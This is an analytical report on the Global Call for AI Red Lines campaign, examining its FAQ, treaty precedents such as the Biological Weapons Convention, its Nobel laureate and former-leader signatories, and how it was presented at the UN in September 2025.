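That is a reasonable argument for a line on self-improvement, but the FAQ's line has a large gap. It forbids self-improvement only when no human has explicitly authorised it, and the most likely route to superintelligence is a company that authorises it. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, with their managers' full approval. The reader also raised the problem that a person who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions might hardly slow the process down. To block the precursors, the rule would have to limit how much of their research companies may choose to automate. That would be far more controversial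 than anything in the FAQ, and employees of several of these companies are among the signatories.

### Present harms beside future ones

The statement lists disinformation, the manipulation of children, unemployment and human rights violations in the same sentence as engineered pandemics. The Global Call for AI Red Lines press release describes recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI as early glimpses of far greater dangers.

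The organisers have not explained this choice in detail, but the press release highlights that support had spread beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. An economist or a children's charity has more reason to sign a text that mentions jobs or children. Mentioning present harms also makes the warning easier to believe, since readers can check them.

The drawback is that some of the harms don't suit a red line. None of the FAQ's examples would prevent mass unemployment, and it is hard to think of a sensible prohibition that would. Habryka's mock ban on AI that threatens jobs was meant to be absurd, but it addresses a risk the statement lists. At the launch, no example directly addressed disinformation either, and the closest was the ban on impersonating humans.

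Including present harms also brings disputes over them into the negotiation. Cizem says one barrier to red lines is that governments are asked to prevent possible future harms while they cannot agree about unacceptable things happening now. China and the United States might both want to stop AI from escaping human control, but they are much less likely to agree on what counts as mass surveillance or disinformation.

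### The date, enforcement and the treaty precedents

The statement's last sentence is its most specific. It sets a date, which gave journalists and governments something to check that the Beijing statement had not provided. The request for enforcement also had a historical reason. The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 as proof that rivals can cooperate despite mutual distrust, but a reader objected that the convention was a poor model.

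The Convention had no means of verification. The United States had already given up its offensive programme, but the Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its own, using new genetic engineering techniques to develop pathogens. When researchers later asked former Soviet biologists why, some said they had believed the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise have been pointless. The lack of inspections therefore let the Soviet Union hide its violation and also helped to persuade it that others were cheating.

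Segerie replied that the team knew this history and had put verification and enforcement into the text because of it. He thought an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would already help a great deal. That is a fair answer, but the Convention suggests that verification is the harder part of the demand, since governments agreed on the prohibition but not on the checks. AI would probably be harder to inspect than a weapons laboratory, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

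The campaign's other precedents are mixed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspections, but it lets five states keep their weapons, whereas the call would apply the same thresholds to every developer. The Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, which factories produced in measurable quantities and industry could replace.

The press release also cites the UN Declaration on Human Cloning, whose history may be a discouraging parallel for the campaign. In the early 2000s, almost every government opposed cloning to produce babies, but negotiations on a treaty failed because some governments insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The call postponed the equivalent argument about where to draw the lines for AI.

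For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, several participants in London suggested asking international courts to apply the existing conventions to AI, because a new agreement might be weaker. Governments would then not have to negotiate the prohibition again, but this would not add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention.

### The FAQ by mid-2026

Segerie said after the launch that the next step was to push for concrete red lines, and by mid-2026 the FAQ on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website had become more specific. It now gave ten examples, two of them new. One covers child sexual abuse material and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. The other, a separate entry for disinformation, would ban AI systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations, for instance during an election.

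The organisers also expanded the cyberattack example, which now names three minimum cases. One is an AI system that carries out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure by itself. Another is a system that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, which at least suggests something to measure.

The additions seem to come partly from the campaign's workshops. The new text on children repeats several points from the London session, including child-rights assessments before release and monitoring afterwards. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The word "independently" overstates this, because the campaign had published examples in most of these areas before the workshops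 began. The London participants also discussed critical infrastructure and human rights, and The Future Society noted that they did not all agree on the red lines discussed there.

The list of precedents had also grown to include the Mine Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The latter is a much better model for verification, since its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons. Segerie had offered to see whether the team could add a caveat about the Biological Weapons Convention, but the FAQ still presented it as a success and did not mention the Soviet violation.

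The organisers can revise the FAQ at any time because nobody signed it, and they warn on the page that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. A delegation proposing a ban on self-replication could therefore quote the campaign's wording, but could not claim that the former presidents and Nobel laureates had endorsed it.

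## Choosing Nobel laureates and former leaders as messengers

The organisers compromised a good deal on the text to get well-known people to sign it and act as the campaign's messengers to governments. The signature form on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website is for people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and the team reviews each submission before publishing it. A few hundred signatures would be a poor result for an ordinary petition, so this campaign depended almost entirely on who signed.

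### What each kind of signatory could offer

The organisers have not explained why they approached particular people, so any account of their reasons is a guess based on the signatories' careers and how the campaign presented them.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supplied scientific authority. Both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize in physics. A diplomat who cannot judge a technical argument about loss of control can still see that two founders of the field take it seriously. Other laureates were experts on other risks in the statement. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu can speak about mass unemployment, and Jennifer Doudna helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which is relevant to engineered pandemics.

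Maria Ressa offered moral standing as a co-founder of Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, and winner of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She is not a technical expert on AI, but she knows disinformation from her own work. Like most delegations in the General Assembly, she comes from a developing country.

Juan Manuel Santos and Enrico Letta had led the governments of Colombia and Italy. Mary Robinson had been president of Ireland, a largely ceremonial office, so she was probably more useful as a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She and Santos also belong to The Elders, a group of former leaders that Santos chairs.

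Two less famous signatories had the most relevant experience. Csaba Kőrösi presided over the General Assembly's 77th session, so he knows how a proposal gets onto the agenda and which objections tend to stop it. Ahmet Üzümcü directed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check compliance with a treaty, as AI red lines need a similar body to do. In a March 2026 report, the OPCW began to list ways of misusing AI for chemical weapons, and the call's organisers suggest that such work could form the basis of red lines.

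The company insiders included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The website also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. People who ask for limits on their own employer's products are more believable because they seem to be speaking against their interests. A sceptic could say that warnings about how powerful AI will become also advertise the companies that sell it. Journalists still found the insiders newsworthy. *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, opens with the Nobel laureates and the scientists at AI companies.

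Signatories from China helped answer the objection that red lines would only slow down the West. They included Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Transformer also names Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy signed too, as did the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models. The leading American developers did not sign as companies. An institute in Beijing would probably not sign an appeal that the Chinese government strongly disliked, but its signature is weak evidence of how a Chinese delegation would vote.

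The breadth of the list may also have made it slightly harder for Chinese diplomats to praise it in public. The press release describes Audrey Tang as "Taiwan's first Digital Minister". Taiwan is not a UN member, and China objects to anything that treats it as a state.

### How many laureates and leaders signed

The campaign's totals are accurate as far as anyone can check them, but its categories are broad.

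| | At launch, 22 September 2025 | On the website, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | More than 200 | More than 300 |
| Organisations | 70 | More than 90 |
| Former heads of state and ministers | 9 | 11 |
| Nobel laureates | 10 | 12, by the profiles shown |
| Nobel and Turing winners together | Not given | 15 |

Of the 12 people whose profiles mention a Nobel Prize, nine won it personally. Ressa and Santos won for peace, Hinton, John Hopfield and Giorgio Parisi for physics, Doudna for chemistry, and Stiglitz, Acemoglu and Oliver Hart for economics. The other three are connected to prizes that went to organisations. Üzümcü received the 2013 Peace Prize on behalf of the OPCW, and the climate scientists Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini held posts in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change when it shared a Peace Prize. Adding Bengio, Yao and Joseph Sifakis, who have a Turing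 Award but no Nobel, gives the website's total of 15.

Unless a laureate has since left the list, at least one of the ten laureates counted at the launch was therefore connected to the prize through an organisation, probably Üzümcü. This connection is clear from his profile but not from the total. His former job already makes him a strong signatory, so the campaign gained little by counting him as a laureate.

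The category "former heads of state or ministers" is even broader. Transformer counted two former heads of state at the launch, Robinson and Santos. Letta was a head of government, which would leave six ministers among the nine. The profiles now on the website include a third former president, Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and six former ministers. Yanis Varoufakis was Greece's finance minister, and others were responsible for employment, education, the environment or digital affairs. None is listed as a former foreign or defence minister, although those ministries usually handle arms control.

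The website wrongly describes Gustavo Béliz, a former minister, as "Former Governor of Argentina", but only Argentina's provinces have governors. *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*, an announcement by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that signed the call, gives him the same title.

Press coverage sometimes dropped the word "former". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) ran with a photograph of leaders gathered at the General Assembly. A reader who saw only the headline and photograph would conclude that some of those leaders had signed.

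### Who was missing, and who held office

No serving head of state or government signed the call. Transformer pointed out that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign either. Their companies had pledged in Seoul to set their own risk thresholds, and a chief executive's signature would have suggested that the company would also accept thresholds set by others. An employee's signature did not require the company to take a position. According to the campaign, chief executives of leading AI companies have since called publicly for international oversight.

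Employees have also gone further on their own. The organisers cite an open letter from early 2026 in which over a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The letter probably put more pressure on the companies than a few senior signatories to an appeal to governments, because companies depend on their staff.

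Several signatories held public office. Anna Ascani is a vice-president of the Italian Chamber of Deputies. Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky sit in the European Parliament, where Benifei helped lead work on the EU's AI Act. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron are members of the British House of Lords, and Scott Wiener has written AI safety legislation as a California state senator.

The legislators who signed the call cannot commit a state. Their opinions are their own and often differ from their government's, and they do not instruct its ambassador to the UN. Ascani's signature is therefore not evidence of Italy's position. Legislators can still help the campaign after the launch by questioning ministers, voting on a treaty or writing a red line into domestic law. Wiener and Benifei had already worked on AI laws that bind companies, while few of the former presidents had.

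Adetola Salau, whom the website lists as a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister, may be the signatory closest to a serving government. An adviser does not speak for the minister or for Nigeria at the UN.

### The argument over former leaders

One of the main advantages of former leaders is access. A former president often knows serving leaders personally and can get a meeting that a Paris non-profit would wait months for. This mattered because the plan needed a few governments to start it, and persuading one prime minister could have helped more than all the press coverage. The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries since the launch, but it does not say whether the famous signatories arranged any of it.

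The other advantage is the freedom to speak without government approval. A UN ambassador speaks on instructions from the capital, where several ministries may first have to agree on a sentence about AI. Robinson could back the call the day she read it, without having to consider a trade dispute with the United States or an AI company's plans to build a data centre in Ireland.

But former leaders can speak freely largely because their words no longer commit anyone, and delegations know this. A former leader's successors may also come from a rival party and dislike the association. For example, Letta once led Italy's main centre-left party, and a right-wing coalition was governing Italy when the call came out.

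Another weakness is that some signatories lack expertise in AI. Experience negotiating peace in Colombia, for example, does not prepare someone to test an AI system for self-replication. One reader of the call objected online that a Nobel Prize or a presidency does not mean that someone understands the subject, and argued that change would have to come from ordinary people. The objection is fair to some signatories but not all. Hinton and Bengio know as much about neural networks as anyone, while the publication Transformer found the actor Stephen Fry "slightly incongruous". The statement also covers so many subjects that no signatory is an expert in all of them.

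A list like this is also easy to dismiss as the view of an elite. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Transformer quotes, criticizes international efforts that promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". A government with this view expects to hear from former UN officials, European politicians and professors at famous universities, so more of them would not have helped. A retired American general or a conservative senator might have helped, but the campaign did not highlight anyone of that kind.

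Laureates also sign many appeals, and each new one is probably worth less. An assembly of Nobel laureates in Chicago in 2025 asked states to talk more about military AI. In July 2026 a similar assembly at the Vatican issued the Rome Declaration, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and for the means to monitor and halt AI that improves itself automatically. The declaration was more specific than the Global Call, but Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wrote that its practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

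The Scientific Panel's members elected two of the messengers, Bengio and Ressa, as co-chairs at its first meeting on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations. Annalena Baerbock then welcomed them to an informal meeting of the General Assembly to brief delegations on the Panel's work. The position gave them much better access to delegations than a signature could. It also limited what they could say, since the Panel's reports must be non-prescriptive and its co-chairs can hardly use a briefing to campaign for prohibitions. A hostile government could also cite their signatures as proof that the Panel had already made up its mind.

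### Do prominent messengers persuade officials?

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether a Nobel laureate or former president can change a diplomat's position. The closest experiments used academics, local officials or members of the public, and they support different parts of the campaign's approach.

A Nobel Prize affects how experts judge work in the laureate's own field. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review an economics paper by the laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. They sent about 3,300 invitations, according to the news story *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. More people also agreed to review the paper when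 they saw Smith's name.

That is a very large effect from changing only the name on a paper. It supports using Hinton and Bengio to speak about AI, and perhaps Doudna about pathogens, but it does not show that Smith's name would have helped a paper on chemistry. The reviewers also only had to judge quality, whereas a government that accepts a red line has to give something up.

A field experiment in Peru comes closer to lobbying. Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson (2018), in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, had students contact 2,251 government officials, mostly by email, and offer to demonstrate a website about research on development policy. American students received positive replies from 13.9% of the officials they approached and met with 7.2%, compared with 6.4% and 4.3% for Peruvian students. The offer was the same, so the messenger's nationality roughly doubled the chance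 of a positive reply.

Some officials also heard that colleagues had already expressed interest. This made no measurable difference, as 10.0% of them replied positively, compared with 10.5% of the rest. The experimenters suggest that officials may prefer to make up their own minds, or may leave the work to colleagues who have already agreed. If diplomats behave the same way, having the right person ask for a meeting would help the campaign, but a list of 200 people who already agree might not. A government could also conclude from a long list that it can leave red lines to others.

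This comparison has limits. The students asked for half an hour of an official's time, not for a treaty, and the preference for Americans may not exist outside Peru. Unlike the students, a signatory such as Santos once belonged to the group he wants to persuade.

Officials respond to good evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an online experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) reports a survey in which American state and local policymakers moved towards expert findings whether or not these suited their party. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced Lee's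 published results almost perfectly.

These experiments tested the content of a message, not the fame of the messenger. A local official choosing a housing policy also has more room to change course than an ambassador with instructions. The results still suggest a problem for the call, which offers diplomats many impressive names and almost no evidence. The organisers put the studies in the FAQ instead.

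*Credible Surrogates* reports two survey experiments on foreign intervention, in which people responded better to invented think-tank experts and human rights advocates than to real presidential candidates. The speakers' credentials and organisations had little influence by themselves, but matching the speaker to the argument helped somewhat. These results are a reason to have Üzümcü talk about inspections and Ressa about disinformation, and to be careful about putting politicians first.

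Endorsements can also damage the endorser. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* reports an experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president. Learning of the endorsement did not change participants' views of the candidates, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest effect. But it led Donald Trump's supporters to place less value on what the journal published about COVID-19. Red lines are much less partisan than an election, but if Americans come to see them as one party's cause, scientists who signed could lose some of the trust that made them useful messengers.

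Two experiments included diplomats, but neither varied the messenger. *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* involved more than 250 American national security officials and found that in a crisis, diplomats base their advice on reputation, while military officials think about capabilities. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (Scholten and Zhirkov, 2025) compared the policy preferences of State Department employees with those of ordinary citizens. A diplomat who cares about reputation might respond to public pressure from a laureate, though this is speculation.

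Together, the experiments offer some evidence that famous messengers can get an audience to listen, especially on subjects they know, but much less evidence that this attention changes policy.

### The laureates and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for the international trade in conventional weapons, is probably the closest precedent for the campaign's use of messengers. Its best-known advocate was Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

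Accounts differ over who started the push for an arms trade treaty. The Tico Times' *Landmark arms trade treaty spearheaded by Costa Rica's ex-president Oscar Arias* (2014) credits Arias's foundation with beginning to draft a code of conduct for arms sales. Amnesty International's *The long journey towards an Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) traces the idea to four non-governmental organisations that met in London in 1993 and 1994, before Arias joined them. In either case, Arias and a group of fellow laureates launched a code with specific rules in New York in 1997, before they had a government's backing.

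The laureates' fame did little to persuade specialists. In November 2000 the laureates and Amnesty asked Costa Rica's UN mission to send a revised draft to every member state. "We were laughed at by the disarmament experts", Amnesty's Brian Wood recalled. Friendlier diplomats said the legal provisions needed more work, and many governments were busy with a separate process on small arms. The organisations went back to legal scholars and produced a new version with about 200 references to existing international standards. Wood says a core group of governments then began to take it very seriously.

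The campaign then looked for much broader support. In 2003 Amnesty, Oxfam and a network of groups working on small arms launched it in more than 100 countries and collected photographs of a million supporters. The number of sympathetic governments rose from a handful in 2001 to more than 50 by early 2005. The largest single gain seems to have come from a serving minister, the British foreign secretary Jack Straw. After he announced his government's support in September 2004, France and the rest of the EU followed.

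By 2006 Arias was president of Costa Rica again. His government joined Argentina, Australia, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom in sponsoring the first General Assembly resolution on the treaty, something he had been unable to do as a laureate. On the eve of the committee vote that October, 15 laureates published a letter of support. Amnesty International UK's *Nobel Peace Prize laureates support call for an Arms Treaty* lists three organisations among them, including Amnesty itself. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December, with 153 votes in favour and only the United States against.

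Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, according to *Arms Trade Treaty* by Woolcott, the Australian ambassador who presided over the final negotiations. The General Assembly did not adopt the treaty until 2 April 2013, when it voted 154 to 3 in favour, with 23 abstentions.

It is impossible to say how much of this the laureates caused. Woolcott credits a civil society campaign that they supported, and the British announcement and years of legal work might have been enough without them. They seem to have kept the idea alive while few governments wanted it, and their connection with Costa Rica gave it a route into the UN. Nine years passed between the laureates' code and the first resolution, and more than six between the resolution and the treaty, whereas the Global Call for AI Red Lines allowed 15 months for the whole process.

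They also started without a government to champion the agreement, and several months after the launch CeSIA still listed finding one among its open tasks. It gave Costa Rica as an example of a country that had led on AI at the UN, because Costa Rica and Spain had steered the negotiations on the Dialogue.

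## Using the week to reach governments

Without a government to speak for it in New York, the campaign depended mainly on supporters whom the UN had invited for other reasons.

| When | Meeting | Who spoke for red lines | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September, 9 a.m. | The UN's 80th anniversary | Maria Ressa, as a Nobel laureate | Delegations in the General Assembly Hall |
| 22 September | Press briefing | Niki Iliadis and Stuart Russell, for the organisers | Reporters |
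| 24 September | Security Council open debate on AI | Yoshua Bengio, as an expert briefer | Council members and other states, some represented by their leaders |
| 25 September | AI Safety Connect | Anthony Aguirre, as a keynote speaker, with Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Officials, researchers, companies and non-profits |
| 25 September, 3 p.m. | Launch of the Dialogue | No organiser in the planned opening or closing segment | Delegations, UN agencies and registered outside groups |

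### Ressa's speech

Ressa announced the call at a ceremony the day before the general debate opened. The United Nations' programme, *High-level Plenary Meeting of the General Assembly to commemorate the 80th anniversary* (2025), lists her as one of three "eminent speakers" who were to reflect on the role of the UN. The others were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway.

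She spoke in the Assembly Hall, at a meeting that the Assembly's President had convened, but the programme also included a choir, a video and a poem, and delegations had nothing to decide. Some accounts don't make this clear. Marcus wrote that she had delivered the call "to the UN General Assembly", and Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes her speech as an opening address to the Assembly.

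Ressa probably spoke for less than ten minutes, since the recording in the United Nations' *High-level plenary meeting to commemorate the eightieth anniversary* (2025) runs for 61 minutes and also includes speeches by Annalena Baerbock, António Guterres and the two former leaders. Most of her speech seems to have been about disinformation. According to American Community Media's *Maria Ressa on Social Media, Disinformation, and the Global Threat to Democracy*, she blamed "surveillance capitalism" for an "information Armageddon" and spoke about the more than 240 journalists killed in Gaza. She then asked governments to end the impunity of big technology companies, invest in alternative infrastructure for trust, and put firm global safeguards on AI.

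AI was therefore the subject of one of the three demands, and it was also mentioned as a cause of disinformation. Some coverage left that demand out. Xinhua's *World leaders call for renewed commitment to UN Charter* (2025) mentions AI only as a driver of the information Armageddon. Lagon's *When facts become survival*, a column in a Philippine newspaper, lists the same first two demands, but its third is to link information integrity to peace, inclusion and the climate. Lagon does use the phrase "red lines", but for rules he would like local politicians in the Philippines to adopt, such as a ban on taxpayer-funded troll farms.

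It is not surprising that she didn't give more of the speech to AI, since the UN had asked her to talk about the UN and disinformation is the subject she knows best. Her other appearances around that time also emphasized disinformation. Malor (2025), in *UNGA80*, introduced an interview with her as a warning that people were deliberately using lies as a weapon. At a Clinton Global Initiative session a few days after the speech, she asked whether humanity would stay in charge or whether machines and the corporations that run them would dictate terms. Her question is close to the concern about loss of control in the call, but MediaPost's column about the session, *'Information Armageddon'*, does not mention red lines.

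### The press briefing and the coverage

The organisers briefed reporters on the same day, when they could focus entirely on the call. Iliadis said that voluntary pledges were not enough and that companies' own safety policies could not provide real enforcement. She wanted an independent global institution to eventually define, monitor and enforce the red lines. Russell said companies could comply by not building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) until they know how to make it safe.

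Both answers went well beyond the statement delegations had heard in the Assembly Hall that morning and gave reporters a much more specific proposal.

Much of the coverage led with the call's supporters. *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* (Welle, 2025) has a headline about the lack of international policy, but its subheading lists an OpenAI co-founder, Anthropic's security chief and Geoffrey Hinton. *Red lines for AI* (Europe.Table, 2025) mentions former heads of state and Nobel laureates in its headline. An official who only skimmed the news would have learned who wanted red lines but not what they might prohibit.

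A report by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, was probably more useful to the campaign, because a diplomat preparing for the Dialogue could have taken a policy from Russell's comments in it. The report mentioned the appeal in a longer story about the UN's plans for AI, which also included the complaint that UN bureaucracy moves too slowly for the technology. Russell compared AI with medicines and nuclear plants, whose makers have to prove they are safe before selling them, and suggested that UN oversight of AI could resemble that of civil aviation.

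### Bengio at the Security Council

Two days later Yoshua Bengio addressed a much more powerful audience at the Security Council's open debate on AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the debate, and other presidents and prime ministers were in the chamber. Guterres spoke first and Bengio second. Bengio told them that he chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by more than 100 experts with a mandate from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

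He spent one 35-word sentence on red lines in a briefing that runs to roughly 1,300 words in the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on "Artificial intelligence and international peace"*. He said that he and about 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had come together that week to support international red lines against unacceptable AI risks. He did not name the call, mention the end of 2026 or give an example of a red line. His next point was that governments need more visibility into AI development and more control over it.

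Most of the briefing described risks. Bengio said that if current trends continue, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He warned in particular that a few companies or countries could gain too much power, that criminals or states could use AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and that people could lose control of the most advanced systems. He wanted governments to plan for loss of control even if its probability was small.

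His remarks on verification may have helped the campaign more than the sentence on red lines. He said that countries may not trust each other and so need agreements they can check, and that researchers were developing software and hardware to make this possible. He referred the Council to a brief on the subject by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Diplomats who deal with arms control would have recognised the verification problem immediately. But no one could have learned from the briefing alone that there was a campaign with a request and a deadline.

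Bengio may have held back on purpose. He was there to inform the Council, and an expert who uses that time to promote a petition he has signed risks losing the trust that got him invited.

Of the debate's first three speakers, Guterres proposed the most specific prohibitions, though he never used the words "red lines". He repeated his demand for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and wanted states to conclude a binding instrument "by next year", which was also the call's deadline. He added that any decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans. Both prohibitions were among the eight examples of red lines on the campaign's website at the launch. A delegation could support them by agreeing with the Secretary-General, without mentioning the call.

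Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, spoke after Bengio and gave the Council quite different priorities. She asked for public money for risky research, shared data and computing power, and training for countries that the AI industry has left out, but no prohibitions. Many governments had come to the UN's AI talks hoping for this kind of help, so her requests competed with Bengio's for the few minutes each delegation had to reply.

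### AI Safety Connect

The AI Safety Connect meeting on 25 September was the only event besides the press briefing where the organisers had a slot to discuss red lines. AI Safety Connect is a series of meetings on AI risk. Its founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, also co-founded The Future Society, so the hosts were sympathetic to the organisers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines press release gives the venue as UN Headquarters, but the meeting was not part of the Assembly's official programme.

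According to Communications of the ACM, four serving officials were among the opening speakers: Elina Valtonen, Finland's foreign minister; Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development; Minyoung Han, a director general for scientific affairs in the South Korean government; and S. Krishnan, the secretary of India's electronics and IT ministry. They spoke mainly about human rights, public trust and wide access to AI.

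Krishnan may have been the most valuable person in the room for the campaign. The organisers' plan relied on the summit in India the following February, five months away, and Krishnan was a senior official in the host government. Valtonen mattered because a foreign minister can normally tell her country's UN ambassador what to say.

After the opening, Bengio gave much the same warnings as he had at the Security Council. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that "certain systems should not be built or deployed" and described the call as evidence of "a very strong consensus". That overstated the agreement, because the signatories had not agreed on any particular red line and people who choose to sign an appeal are a poor sample of opinion.

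Aguirre then joined Iliadis and Segerie for a panel. Iliadis asked whether red lines would stop innovation, as many people fear. Aguirre answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and that diplomacy had prevented the worst outcomes of nuclear technology. The question was reasonable, because a finance or technology ministry would probably raise it first. But all three panellists supported red lines. A sceptical official on the panel might have told the audience what a government would want in return for accepting a ban.

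The next panel included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole described how the Forum works with its members to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A joint panel with the organisers could have been a chance to ask Crampton whether Microsoft would accept a threshold set by someone else.

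It is unclear whether any of the four officials stayed for these discussions. Ministers often leave such events after speaking, especially in a week when they have several meetings a day.

### The launch of the Dialogue

On the same afternoon, governments opened the Dialogue in the Trusteeship Council Chamber. The United Nations' concept note, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists seven opening speakers: Baerbock, Guterres, the prime ministers of Spain and Bhutan, Costa Rica's foreign minister, a minister from the United Arab Emirates and a Chinese vice minister. A representative of Youth for Privacy was to close the meeting. None of the Call's organisers is listed. The note was only a plan, and it changed in at least one respect, since Al Jundi, an Emirati magazine, names a different minister as the United Arab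 Emirates' participant.

The two hours in between were for statements from the floor, with outside groups speaking among the states. An organiser or signatory could have spoken then, but there is no public evidence of whether one did. The UN circulated the list of floor speakers through its online portal for delegations.

Competition for those slots must have been severe. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, promised that all 193 countries would have a seat at the table, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. But the programme allowed only 125 minutes for statements, at three minutes each, with microphones that cut off automatically. That left time for at most 41 speakers, and outside groups had to share those places with governments and UN agencies.

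The meeting's subject would have allowed a statement on red lines, because the first of the four guiding questions was about the main international risks of AI and the second was about governance arrangements. But the UN had planned the opening differently. Three of the seven speakers were there to show how AI could produce economic growth in developing countries, and CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes development as a main theme of the meeting.

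In his speech at the launch, Guterres talked about policy, science and capacity, and announced consultations on a fund to help countries build up their AI skills and computing power. He did not mention red lines. Neither did Baerbock, the Assembly's President, although she quoted Ressa by name, three days after Ressa had announced the call in the Assembly Hall. Baerbock treated her as an authority on disinformation, quoting her well-known argument that without facts there can be no truth, and without truth no trust.

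### Getting the call to officials who could act

Of the five occasions, AI Safety Connect gave the organisers the best chance of a useful conversation, because they met officials who worked on the subject and had time to make their case. More powerful people attended the Security Council meeting, but Bengio did not ask them to do anything about the call. The speech and the briefing on the 22nd were mainly useful for publicity, because journalists could report that a Nobel laureate had announced the call at the UN, which sounds more official than a statement on a website.

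The AI events had to compete with the rest of the week for governments' attention. On the day of the launch, leaders also attended the meeting on women's rights, and the Permanent Mission of Liberia to the UN's *80th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* records the promises Liberia's president made there. The Philippine Star's *UN gathers amid its 80th anniversary and a 'free fall'* (2025) describes delegates arriving amid wars, a looming UN budget crisis and doubts about whether the UN was still relevant. The Security Council debate and the opening of the Dialogue both took place during the general debate, so ministers had to choose or send a deputy. Even officials interested only in AI had other events to attend, including UNICC's *Shaping AI for Impact*, which presented AI as shared infrastructure and a global public good.

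The organisers could have controlled the timing. Outside groups had to register for the Dialogue's launch by 17 September and say whether they wanted to speak. Governments had to join the speakers' list by 5 p.m. on the 19th. Both deadlines had passed before the call became public. To get a red line into a national statement, the organisers would have had to approach a friendly delegation privately in the first half of September, ideally with a sentence or two that would fit in a three-minute statement. A small opening remained after the launch. Delegations could submit their texts until two hours before speaking, so a country already on the list could have added a sentence as late as Thursday morning.

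## Did any delegation take the call up in September 2025?

There is no evidence that any delegation named or endorsed the call in September 2025. Guatemala's came closest. On 25 September, three days after the launch, its foreign minister suggested that the Security Council could set "red lines" for AI, and his three examples closely matched ones on the campaign's website. Dozens of other governments spoke in favour of AI rules or against weapons that kill without human control, but most would probably have said much the same without the call.

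### Five degrees of uptake

A government could respond to the call in ways that cost it almost nothing or in ways that tied it down for years. From the weakest response to the strongest, a delegation could:

1. support AI rules in general
2. back a prohibition that matches one of the campaign's examples
3. use the term "red lines"
4. name or endorse the call
5. offer to sponsor a text or host a negotiation

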